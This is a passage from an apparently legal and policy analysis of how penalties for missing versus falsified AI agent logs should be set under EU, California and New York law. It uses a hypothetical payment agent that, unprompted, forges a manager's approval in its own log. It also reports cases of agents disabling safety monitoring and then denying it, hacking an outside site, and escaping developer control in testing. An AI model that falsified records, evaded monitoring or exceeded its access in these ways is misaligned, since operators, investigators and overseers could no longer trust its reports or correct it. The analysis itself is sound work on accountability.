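| How the AI Office asks | Cap if the company refuses | Cap if the company sends a false log |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | No fine | €7.5 million or 1% |
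| Formal decision | €15 million or 3%, plus daily payments | €7.5 million or 1% |

Under a simple request, a company can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for lying but nothing for staying silent, which is the order the thesis recommends. It can therefore avoid a fine without lying, like a suspect with a right to silence. Under a formal decision, refusing to answer can cost more than lying. The daily payments for refusing can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year. After 73 days at that rate, the daily payments alone would equal the maximum fine for lying.

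Once the AI Office discovers that a company has falsified a log, it can use the daily payments against that company too, to force it to comply with the original decision. But because the payments start only after discovery, they do little to deter a company that expects its false log to go undetected.

A company can also lose its settlement over a false log. The AI Office can close an investigation in return for binding promises, but it can reopen the case if it relied on misleading information.

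The AI Office has five years to fine a company for a breach, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. Unless another duty requires the company to preserve the evidence, it can lawfully delete the log that would prove the breach after six months. The office could still impose a fine for another four and a half years, but it may no longer be able to prove the breach. The office can order a company to keep whatever the office considers necessary, and breaking that order falls under the higher cap. This power helps only if the office suspects something before the company deletes the log.

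### The same cap for everything about a model

The Act sets separate rules and fines for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models, and developers of the riskiest ones must also track serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to keep anything like Article 12's automatic log. The EU's voluntary code gives some detail on what to keep and for how long.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies if it ignores a request for documents, refuses access to the model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

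Equal caps bring back the problem of Stigler's thief. A frontier developer that has a damaging test result faces a fine of up to 3% whether it withholds the result or alters it. The Commission will notice if a document it asked for is missing, but it may never notice an alteration. It must consider the gravity of a breach when it sets a fine, so it could fine the forgery more heavily. But if it also wants to punish a complete refusal severely, the cap limits how much more it can fine a forgery.

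The split between models and systems also creates an odd gap in the maximum fines for a frontier developer that sells its own agent. If a developer with €20 billion in turnover sends the AI Office a false record, the fine is capped at €600 million when the office is investigating the model, but at €200 million when it is investigating the agent built on that model.

### California's single price

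California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which it defines by how much computing power they use in training. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires them to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

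The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For larger developers, it also bans such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. But a statement isn't a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer tests a model properly, reports that it can't help anyone build a weapon, and later turns out to be wrong, this exception should protect the developer. A developer that sincerely believed the same thing without running any tests would have a weaker claim to the exception.

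Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from lying about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no penalty for them.

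For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, or about 17 hours' worth. The EU's cap for a general-purpose model developer of that size would be 15 times as high.

When the maximum penalty is the same for a missing report and a false one, a developer can expect to pay less for whichever the state is less likely to notice. A missing report is easy to notice because anyone can see that a new model has come out without one. If the state always notices a missing report but catches only one false report in five, and fines the developer the maximum $1 million each time, a missing report costs $1 million on average and a false one costs $200,000.

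A missing incident report, unlike a missing log, can be harder to catch than a false one. A report is due only after an incident, and the state may not know that an incident happened. Suppose the state discovers one in ten unreported incidents and one in five false reports. The average penalty is then $100,000 for failing to report and $200,000 for reporting falsely. Raising only the penalty for false reports could therefore lead developers to report fewer incidents.

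### Does either state require logs?

Neither state's law requires a developer to keep a log of what its AI systems do. Under SB 53's main retention rule, a developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from what it publishes but must keep the full text for five years.

SB 53's penalty clause doesn't list failing to keep redacted text. A developer that blacked out an embarrassing passage and then lost the original might therefore owe nothing under the law, although the attorney general could argue that the published document no longer complied with it.

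If a developer promises in its own framework to log everything its agents do in-house and then doesn't, it has broken the framework and can owe $1 million. A developer that makes no such promise doesn't run this risk, so a cautious lawyer drafting the framework has a reason to leave logging out or describe it vaguely.

### New York's audit trail, before and after

New York came close to requiring an audit trail. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers had to keep the auditor's summary report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). PYMNTS reported that developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This rule would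 have made false test records much easier to detect, because outsiders could have checked a reported result by repeating the test.

Hochul signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments dropped the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also removed the protection for employees who report safety problems, which California's law still has. Removing that protection weakens the rule against false statements most, because that rule depends more on informants than the rule on missing reports does.

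New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the same two penalty caps for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failures to follow a framework, and the penalties again apply only to large developers. The ban on false statements and its good-faith exception follow California's. The original New York law banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions, as the National Law Review summarised it. The new ban is wider because an official no longer has to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. Both states require developers to keep unredacted text for five years, but New York requires them to report incidents to the regulator faster, within 72 hours.

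The higher cap for later violations could discourage cover-ups. A developer that fails to report an incident has committed one violation. If it then publishes a false statement to hide the incident, that might count as a subsequent violation, with a cap of $3 million. This would be a crude version of Sanchirico's rising fines for each layer of concealment. But the law doesn't define "subsequent", and a court could decide that it means a violation after an earlier penalty. And if a developer lies first and then files a report late, the higher cap would instead apply to the late report.

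Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The department can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, and the same amount for failing to correct false information. The charge stops once the developer corrects the statement, which gives it a reason to do so. At that rate, the penalty for a false statement would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

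### When general law makes forgery a crime

General law can add a much heavier penalty for falsification, including prison. S. 8828 leaves other laws in place, so a developer that breaks it can also face penalties under them. Whether those laws apply depends mostly on the forger's intent and whom the record was meant to deceive.

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, a person who knowingly and wilfully gives the federal government a materially false statement or document can go to prison for up to five years. Section 1519, which has a 20-year maximum, also applies only to federal matters. A developer that lies only to a state office in California or New York will often fall outside both sections. That could change if either state uses its power to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. A developer that chose this route would send the same report to federal officials,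 so a false report could break section 1001.

State criminal law covers some of the rest. In New York, a person who falsifies a business record with intent to defraud commits a misdemeanour. If they also intend to commit or hide another crime, the offence is a felony with up to four years in prison. Business records include computer data, so the law can cover the payment operator's employee who invented an approval, even though no AI law covers his employer. It also covers deleting a true entry, or leaving out an entry the person knows they have a duty to make. Falsifying a log just to hide a breach of the RAISE Act would probably remain a misdemeanour, because the Act creates only civil penalties and the breach isn't a crime.

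California's penal code comes closer to punishing falsified records more severely than missing ones. It is a felony to prepare a false or backdated record to pass off as genuine in an official inquiry, and a misdemeanour to destroy or hide a record to keep it out of such an inquiry.

In Europe, national criminal law serves the same purpose. Under Germany's criminal code, a person who forges a technical record that a device produced automatically, in order to deceive someone in legal dealings, faces up to five years in prison. That offence seems to fit AI logs closely. Such laws make the EU's order of fines less perverse than it looks, at least for the employee who does the forging.

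These crimes require proof of intent, usually against a particular person, so many false records will go unpunished. The statutes also do very little about missing records. Most American businesses that run AI agents have no duty to keep a log, so they can lawfully keep none, but falsifying a log they keep voluntarily can be a felony. In the United States, the worry that companies will keep no logs to avoid heavy penalties for false ones is therefore already a practical one.

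### The caps side by side

| Law | Are logs required? | Cap for a missing record | Cap for a false record | False compared with missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1%; €22.5 million or 4% if both fines apply | One-third to one-half; 1.3 to 1.5 times if both apply |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% | Equal |
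| California SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Equal |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Equal |
| New York disclosure statements | No | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day until corrected | Equal |

The EU entries include the July 2026 amendments, which moved the dates for high-risk systems but did not change the two main caps. New York's requirements could become stricter without a new statute, because the Department of Financial Services can require more reporting by rule, including information about what happened after an incident. Congress could also invalidate both state laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging it to override state AI laws, and Cooley advised companies to keep complying with both unless Congress or a court intervenes.

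## Who answers when the AI agent itself alters the log?

The heaviest penalties for falsifying records, such as 20 years in prison under section 1519 or a default judgment under Rule 37(e), require proof that someone meant to obstruct or deceive. If an AI agent alters a log on its own, there may be no person who had that intent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied doing so.

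Suppose the payment agent can edit its own log, which correctly shows that no manager approved the $4 million transfer. The accounting software won't close a payment without an approval, so the agent, without being told to, replaces that entry with a manager's name. Nobody notices. Months later the operator, believing the log is accurate, hands it to the investigator.

A log altered by the agent misleads its reader as badly as one in which an employee invented an approval, but the operator has been no more dishonest than an operator whose disk failed. Lawmakers could treat the altered entry as a missing record, attribute the agent's act to the operator, hold whoever controls the log's storage liable, or divide liability between the operator and the model's developer. A good rule would put the cost on whoever could have prevented the change most cheaply, without giving that party a strong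 reason to hide the change.

### Treating the altered entry as missing

When an agent alters a log entry, the operator has lost a true record, so a regulator could impose the same penalty on the operator as for any lost record. Nobody would have to decide what the agent intended. The penalty would also give the operator a reason to remove the agent's permission to edit old entries, which is usually easy.

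The weakness is that a dishonest employee could have the agent forge the log. He could tell it to "make sure the approvals are complete" and then delete the instruction. In the earlier example, equal penalties for missing and false logs already made forging the cheapest choice, at an average cost of $1.7 million. If the regulator charged only $100,000, as it might for an honest accident, forging would cost about $820,000.

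Under this rule the operator would have little reason to hide that the agent changed the log, but a strong reason to hide that an employee asked it to. The investigator therefore needs the instructions the agent received as well as the entries it wrote, from a source the employee can't edit.

### Making the operator answer for its agent

Under vicarious liability, employers already pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that the case for this rule is strongest when the employee can't pay for the harm and the employer can supervise him. An AI agent has no money or job to lose, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only through the people who build and run it.

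The law on employees doesn't fully fit AI agents, however. An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the job. *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (Geistfeld, 2024) explains that one common test puts misconduct outside that scope if the employee acted wholly for personal reasons. An agent that fills in an approval to finish a payment seems to be acting for the operator. But if it was following instructions that a thief had hidden in an invoice, a court would have trouble applying a test of personal motive. A rule for agents could instead base liability on whether the operator had given the agent access to the log.

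Vicarious liability can also encourage employers to hide evidence. Kraakman describes an argument from Chu and Qian's *Vicarious liability under a negligence rule* (1995) that if an employer is liable only when its employee was negligent, and its own monitoring provides the best proof of negligence, it has a powerful reason to withhold that proof. Making the employer liable whether or not the employee was negligent weakens this incentive, but doesn't remove it as long as monitoring makes liability more likely.

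Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the payment operator's agent alters its log, and the operator owes $16 million whenever somebody proves it. If the operator never checks the log, investigators find one alteration in five, and the average penalty is $160,000 a year. If it compares the log with the bank's records every night, it finds weaknesses early and halves the chance of an alteration to 2.5%. But investigators can find the results of those comparisons in its files, so the chance of proving an alteration rises to 80%. The average penalty is then $320,000 a year, twice as much as before, even though the checks halved the number of false logs.

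Kraakman reports that Jennifer Arlen found the same perverse effect in corporate crime in 1994, and describes three remedies from later work that he and Arlen wrote together:

- The law can stop regulators from using a company's internal checks against it. That would be a poor choice here, because the nightly comparison may be the only proof that the log is false.
- Regulators can reduce the penalty to offset the extra risk that checking creates. If the operator in the example reports every alteration it finds, a penalty below $6.4 million for each one would make checking worthwhile, ignoring the cost of the checks.
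- A company can owe a small penalty for any misconduct and a much larger one if it failed to monitor properly. The operator might owe $500,000 for an alteration if it ran the comparisons and $16 million if it didn't.

The last approach keeps pressure on the operator both to prevent alterations and to look for them. It also takes more work to apply, because judges have to decide what proper monitoring is and will sometimes get that wrong.

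Kraakman describes a proposal by Polinsky and Shavell that firms should pay for the harm their production causes even if they took care, while employees should be liable only for negligence. Under that rule, an engineer who gave the agent access to the log but followed normal security practice would owe nothing, and would have less reason to hide what the agent did.

### Can a company intend what its software did?

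Holding an operator liable for a log that its AI agent altered is easier to justify than treating the operator as though it had meant to deceive. Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should go.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so companies that use these programs could escape liability under laws that depend on intention. They recommend objective standards, which either ascribe an intention to the program or ask whether its conduct was reasonable. An invented approval normally misleads people who read it, so a court could treat the payment agent's edit as intended to mislead, whatever happened inside the model.

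Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He would treat a program as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The company would then answer for civil and criminal harm the program causes as if a person had caused it. The payment operator would probably meet both conditions. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider convicting the AI itself in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They find that the idea can be made coherent but prefer modest changes to criminal law and more civil liability for people and companies. Fining a payment agent would in any case only take money from its owner.

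For simpler software, courts have examined the state of mind of a person behind it. In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, a Singapore court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules. But nobody who set up the payment agent had planned a false approval, so applying it there would reveal no intent to deceive.

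Objective standards are useful for deciding who pays, and they make it harder for a dishonest operator to escape by blaming its agent, but they are a weak basis for prison. A large extra penalty for falsification is meant to deter someone who is considering a forgery. An operator that didn't know about the edit wasn't considering one, and the example of the nightly checks shows that a larger penalty can make such an operator more reluctant to look for edits.

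### Charging whoever stores the log

A third possibility is to hold whoever controls the log's storage liable, even if they took care. That could be the operator, a cloud company, or the developer if the agent runs on its platform. They can usually stop the agent from editing old entries by changing a permission. Because they would pay regardless of fault, they would gain nothing by hiding carelessness, but they would still gain by hiding the alteration.

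Storage companies can't tell whether an entry was true when it arrived, so the rule could sensibly cover only later changes.

A cloud company that charges an operator $1,000 a year also won't accept a $16 million risk in return. It would raise its price, refuse the business, or require the operator to reimburse it. Kraakman notes that when both parties can pay and can bargain easily, it matters little which one the law charges, because they can shift the cost by contract. If the storage company can't pay, the operator has to remain liable too, or nobody will cover the loss.

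Courts have dealt with a similar question about physical evidence. According to an extract that Alexi reproduces, an opinion in the federal appeal *Milbourn v. Marriott* (1995) reasons that when a jury considers an adverse inference, a storage company's negligence should count against the party that used it. That reasoning now has little effect on electronic records in federal court, because Rule 37(e) no longer allows the inference for negligence, whoever was negligent.

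### Dividing the cost with the developer

Developers can reduce tampering for all their customers at once by changing the model. Suppose 10,000 businesses run agents on the same model, and each year an agent alters the log at 1% of them, causing $400,000 of harm at each. The harm totals $40 million a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if used alone | Harm prevented if the other measure is already in place |
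|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model, halving alterations | $5 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Each operator keeps a copy the agent can't reach, preventing 90% of the harm | $10 million | $36 million | $18 million |

Keeping copies of the log is a better investment than retraining the agent. Once operators have copies, retraining costs more than it saves, so a rule that made the developer pay for every altered log would put much of the cost on the wrong party.

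But a protected copy doesn't help if the agent writes a false entry or gives a false answer to an employee who asks what it did. The operator can solve part of this problem by having another program write the log, but the operator can't retrain the model and may have no way of knowing that it tends to misreport its actions. The developer is better placed to test for that tendency and warn customers, so it should bear at least some of the cost if it fails to do so.

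The Singapore Consensus divides the work of keeping agent records in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues want agent developers to build the logging, including a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. Operators should configure the logging for their own purposes, make it tamper-evident and protect it. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent, including across company boundaries.

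By that standard, the payment operator failed at its task when it let the agent edit old entries. The developer would also have failed if its logging offered no way to prevent such edits. The guidance describes good practice and doesn't assign liability, but a court could use it to judge whether each company took reasonable care.

Dividing liability between the operator and the developer would also give each a reason to produce evidence that the other would rather hide. The operator would want to show that the developer's tests had found tampering, and the developer would want to show what permissions the operator had granted. This benefit disappears if the developer's contract makes the operator accept all the liability.

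Developers face a version of Chu and Qian's problem, because a company that records every time its models misbehave in testing is collecting evidence that later incidents were foreseeable. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's security practices.

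*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The allegations are unproven. If true, they fit the theory, but even if they are false, a developer that kept fewer records might conclude that it had less to fear from such a suit.

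### California's duty to report deception by a model

SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report some deception by their own models. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists "critical safety incidents" that include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count, but deception that surprised the testers in another test could.

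According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 requires a developer to report a model's deception only if it happens in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In the law, "catastrophic risk" means the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore have a duty to report deception before it has hurt anyone.

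The payment agent's edit would fall well short. It deceived the operator and the investigator, not the developer, and it concerned $4 million. If a frontier developer used the same agent to pay its own suppliers, the agent might deceive its developer, but the amount would still be far too small.

Existing law has also not covered some larger incidents. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the US has passed so far wouldn't cover recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

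OpenAI has started publishing such incidents voluntarily. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Johnston objects that voluntary disclosure has its limits, and he would prefer broader laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

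A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but each report could expose the developer to lawsuits. SB 53 reduces that risk by exempting incident reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials can still share them with other parts of government. The public will have to rely on annual summaries, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If few incidents have met the threshold, that summary will contain little about agents that tamper with records.

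### When somebody finds out

An operator that unknowingly hands over an altered log has made a mistake. But if someone there knows the agent altered the log and still presents it as true, that person has falsified it. Suppose an engineer finds the invented approval a few days before the log is due to an investigator. If he tells her, the operator can honestly explain the altered record. If he sends the log without comment to keep her from learning that no one gave the approval, he has the intent that section 1519 requires.

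The operator's choice on Tuesday depends on what reporting costs. Suppose a backup shows the true entry. If the operator reports the alteration, it pays the $4 million for the missing approval plus any penalty for the altered log. If it hides the alteration, it has a 20% chance of owing the $4 million and an added penalty for falsification.

| Penalty if the operator reports the alteration | Total cost of reporting | Added falsification penalty at which hiding costs as much |
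|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $16 million |
| $100,000 | $4.1 million | $16.5 million |
| $1 million | $5 million | $21 million |
| $4.44 million | $8.44 million | $38.2 million |

As with an operator that admits a gap in its log, every extra dollar charged for reporting requires another five dollars of penalty for hiding, so the charge should be low for operators that report promptly. The chance of getting caught is probably higher than 20% once several employees know, which would reduce the extra penalty needed.

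A rule that depends on knowledge also rewards people for not finding out. American courts limit this with the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. An operator that switched off its nightly comparisons after two bad results might fit that description. An operator that never set up any comparisons probably wouldn't, so the rules would need to impose a separate duty to check.

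In a large company, the engineer who finds the alteration and the lawyer who hands over the log may never speak. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but later courts have been reluctant to find an intention to deceive by combining employees' knowledge in this way. Requiring employees to report any alteration they find to whoever hands over the records would make this question less important.

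Automatic alerts could give investigators a firmer date for when the operator had reason to look, even if they came too late to save the $4 million. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, explains how to send safety alerts to a system that the business's own team runs. After an alert stops a task, the guide tells the business to preserve the agent's tool calls and related records, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the agent may have finished an action before the alert arrives.

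According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery and shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the deadline in a similar rule for operators began when a person read the alert, a company could gain time by leaving alerts unread. Starting it when the alert reached the company's system would prevent that, but the deadline would have to allow time to rule out false alarms.

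## How should a penalty schedule for AI logs be built?

Lawmakers could set the penalties so that a payment operator always pays less for handing over an honest log than for having none or forging one. The schedule below does this for an operator whose agent sent $4 million to the wrong accounts because nobody approved the payment. Its amounts are based on the invented detection rates used earlier, so a regulator with real rates would get different amounts.

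The law must first specify which agents need a log, which events belong in it and how long the operator must keep it. It should also require operators to send hashes of their logs to an outsider at short intervals, because several of the penalties work badly without this requirement.

### The price of having no log

Routine inspections allow a small fine. In the earlier example about $44,000 was enough to make logging worthwhile, so the schedule charges $50,000.

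When a log is missing after a loss, presuming that the operator was at fault and letting it prove otherwise is better than relying on a fine. A $50,000 fine is far too small when the log might have shown that the operator owed $4 million, and an enormous fine would also fall on faultless operators with poor filing systems.

American wage law already does something similar. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when an employer hasn't kept the required records of working hours, its employees need only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of their unpaid work. The employer must then prove the exact hours or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it can't, it can't object that the damages are approximate. The rule is still in use. In *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, LLC* (2021), available on Justia, a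 company's timesheets had many gaps. The Department of Labor filled them with testimony that the company had urged employees not to record work before and after their shifts, and an appeals court upheld the result. The court explained in its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that an employer shouldn't benefit from failing to keep the best evidence of what it owes.

In the payment operator's case, the supplier would have to show that the agent sent the money to the wrong account and that the required log is missing. The court would then presume that nobody approved the payment, unless the operator could prove an approval from emails, bank records or other evidence. Lawmakers would have to write this presumption into the statute, because Rule 37(e) stops federal judges from drawing such an inference when the log was lost only through carelessness.

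The presumption removes most of the incentive to have no log, but not all of it. An operator at fault would owe the $4 million only if somebody noticed the gap, which happens in 90% of cases. It would therefore owe $3.6 million on average and still gain a little from having no log. Adding a fine of 15% of the liability, or $600,000, raises the average to $4.14 million. An operator that rebuts the presumption would pay only the $50,000.

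If a manager wipes the log after the investigator calls, the fine should rise to 25% of the liability, or $1 million, and the operator should lose the chance to rebut the presumption. With these penalties, wiping the log costs an average of $4.5 million.

### How much more for a false log, and on what proof?

The heaviest penalty tier should apply only if someone knowingly falsified the log and the falsehood could have affected a reader's conclusion. An entry that nobody knew was wrong should fall in the same tier as a missing record.

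Lawmakers need to decide how certain a court must be that a log was falsified. American civil cases usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, quoted by HR Dive, explained that a stricter standard, such as "clear and convincing evidence", applies only if a statute or the Constitution requires it or in certain other rare cases. A legislature that wants the stricter standard for falsified logs therefore has to write it into the statute.

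The added penalty for forgery should require a stricter standard of proof. Suppose that under the ordinary standard regulators prove 20% of forgeries but wrongly judge 2% of honest logs to be forged, while under the stricter standard those rates are 18% and 0.5%. The added penalty needed to make honesty cheaper than forgery rises only from $17.8 million to $18.7 million, while the average wrongful penalty per honest operator falls from $356,000 to $94,000.

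The regulator should have to prove the falsification, and prosecutors seeking a prison sentence would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For a missing log, the regulator should only have to prove, on the ordinary standard, that the duty existed and the log is missing. The operator should then have to prove any excuse that depends on its own files, such as a failed disk or an agent that changed an entry without being asked.

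The schedule sets the added penalty for falsification at six times the liability the false entry could have hidden, or $24 million. This is more than the $18.7 million because the penalty must also give an operator that has already lost its log a reason to admit the loss rather than invent a new log. Admitting neglect costs $4.6 million, and admitting deliberate destruction costs $5 million. Inventing a log has an 18% chance of costing $28 million, an average of $5.04 million, so even a manager who wiped the log does slightly better by confessing.

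If an outsider holds a hash that exposes the change, the penalty can be much lower. If the chance of proving the forgery is 80%, an added penalty of half the liability, or $2 million, brings the average cost to $4.8 million. This lower rate shouldn't apply to an approval that was false from the start, because the hash doesn't expose it.

Hashes also benefit honest operators, because they allow the penalty to fall from $24 million to $2 million. At a 0.5% risk of a wrongful finding, this reduces an honest operator's average cost of handing over a log from $120,000 to $10,000. Without hashes, a faultless operator might think it safer to have no log and pay the $50,000. The presumption discourages this, because even a 2% chance of failing to rebut it would make having no log more expensive.

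### Who pays, and up to what limit?

For falsification, lawmakers should set one cap based on turnover and another based on the hidden liability, and use whichever is higher. A turnover cap alone is too low when a small company hides a large liability. At 1% of turnover, the EU's rate for misleading replies, a company with $20 million in annual turnover could owe no more than $200,000 for hiding a $4 million liability. A cap based on the hidden liability works in this case, but not when nobody can put a dollar value on what the record concealed, such as a dangerous ability in a new model.

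Fines for neglect can be more lenient toward small companies. Capping the $600,000 fine at 1% of turnover would reduce it to $200,000 for the company with $20 million in turnover. After a loss, having no log would then cost $3.78 million on average, slightly less than having an honest one, but the routine inspections would still make it worthwhile to keep a log before any loss occurs.

Raising or removing the cap on penalties doesn't help if the company can't pay. Without an outside hash, a company with only $10 million has too little to lose to be deterred from forging its logs. With an outside hash, the chance of discovery is 80%, so a $6 million penalty, which the company could pay, is enough to deter it. Small companies therefore need outside hashes more than large ones do.

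The people who falsify logs need penalties of their own, because their interests differ from the company's. Suppose a manager will lose a $200,000 bonus if a missing approval is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 18%, a personal fine on top of the lost bonus would have to exceed $911,000 before hiding the approval lost the manager money on average, and few managers could pay that. A ban from responsible positions, or prison in serious cases, can deter people when a fine they could afford would not. The company shouldn't be allowed to reimburse the fine.

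Investigators can punish the right person only if they know who made each change. US rules on truck drivers' electronic logs, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require trucking companies to give every user a separate account and forbid them to coerce drivers into certifying false records. *Controls for closed systems*, an eCFR section that covers drug makers and others regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures. For AI logs, the heaviest personal penalty should fall on whoever ordered the forgery, and a junior employee who reports the order should get protection.

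### Corrections and broken machines

An operator must be able to fix a mistake without risking $24 million. Trucking rules allow for this by defining an edit as a change to an electronic record that does not overwrite the original, according to FMCSA's *What is the difference between an “edit” and an “annotation”?* (2022), guidance from the agency that regulates American trucking. Whoever makes the edit must add a note giving the reason. In the agency's example, someone changes a period from "off duty" to "on duty, not driving". FMCSA's *Are drivers allowed to edit their records of duty status (RODS)* (2022) adds that the record must keep the original entry and show who made the correction, with the date and time.

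A trucking company can propose an edit to a driver's log, but the driver has to accept or reject it and then certify the record again. This helps guard against a manager who wants to make the log look better after an accident. For AI logs, the person who gave an approval could have the same right over edits to the record of it. If the operator wanted to change the time of a supervisor's approval from 14:10 to 14:02, the supervisor would have to confirm the new time from her own account.

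The drug rules similarly require a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail, and they forbid changes that obscure earlier information. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it tracks.

A correction that meets these conditions should never count as falsification, even if the operator makes it after a lawsuit begins. The city in *Garcia* could have defended its "corrections" much better if it had left the originals in place. An employee who knowingly gives a false reason for an edit has falsified the log and should lose this protection.

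If a truck's logging device malfunctions, the driver must tell the company in writing within 24 hours. The driver must also reconstruct the current day and the previous seven on paper, unless the records survive, and keep a paper log until the device works again. The company has eight days to fix the device and can ask for more time if it explains what it has tried. The company must also keep a backup of its drivers' records on a separate device for six months.

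A payment operator could follow much the same routine:

- tell the regulator within 24 hours of finding the fault
- preserve the damaged log as it is
- rebuild the missing entries from the bank's records, and label them as rebuilt
- have a person approve and record each payment until the log works again

An operator that did this and had taken reasonable care of its log would owe nothing for the gap, and the court would not presume it was at fault. Rebuilt entries need a label because without one they look exactly like invented entries. A mismatched hash should lead the investigator to ask what happened, but it shouldn't by itself prove forgery, since a single flipped bit ruined DigiCert's log.

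### Erasing a name without breaking the chain

Privacy law can require an operator to erase personal data, while an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this conflict in its guidelines on blockchains and rejected technical impossibility as an excuse (EDPB, 2026). If a blockchain's designers made no provision for erasure, the only way to comply may be to delete the whole chain.

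Operators can avoid this problem by keeping personal data out of the permanent log from the start. Suppose the payment agent pays a self-employed cleaner. The operator stores her name and account number in a separate file, along with a long random number called a "salt". It hashes the data and the salt together and puts only the hash in the log. An investigator who gets the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the agent paid this cleaner.

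When the operator no longer has a lawful reason to keep her details, it deletes them along with the salt. The hash stays in the log so that later entries still link correctly to earlier ones, but nobody can work out whom it refers to.

The salt is essential because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. A long random salt makes this guessing infeasible. The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or secret key generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain, and it treats even a salted hash as personal data.

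Another method is to encrypt the personal data in the log and delete the key later. This is simpler, but the encrypted data stays in the log, and someone may eventually break the encryption. A third method uses a cryptographic commitment, which lets the operator prove later what the original data was. If the operator destroys both the data and the secret value needed for that proof, the commitment reveals nothing.

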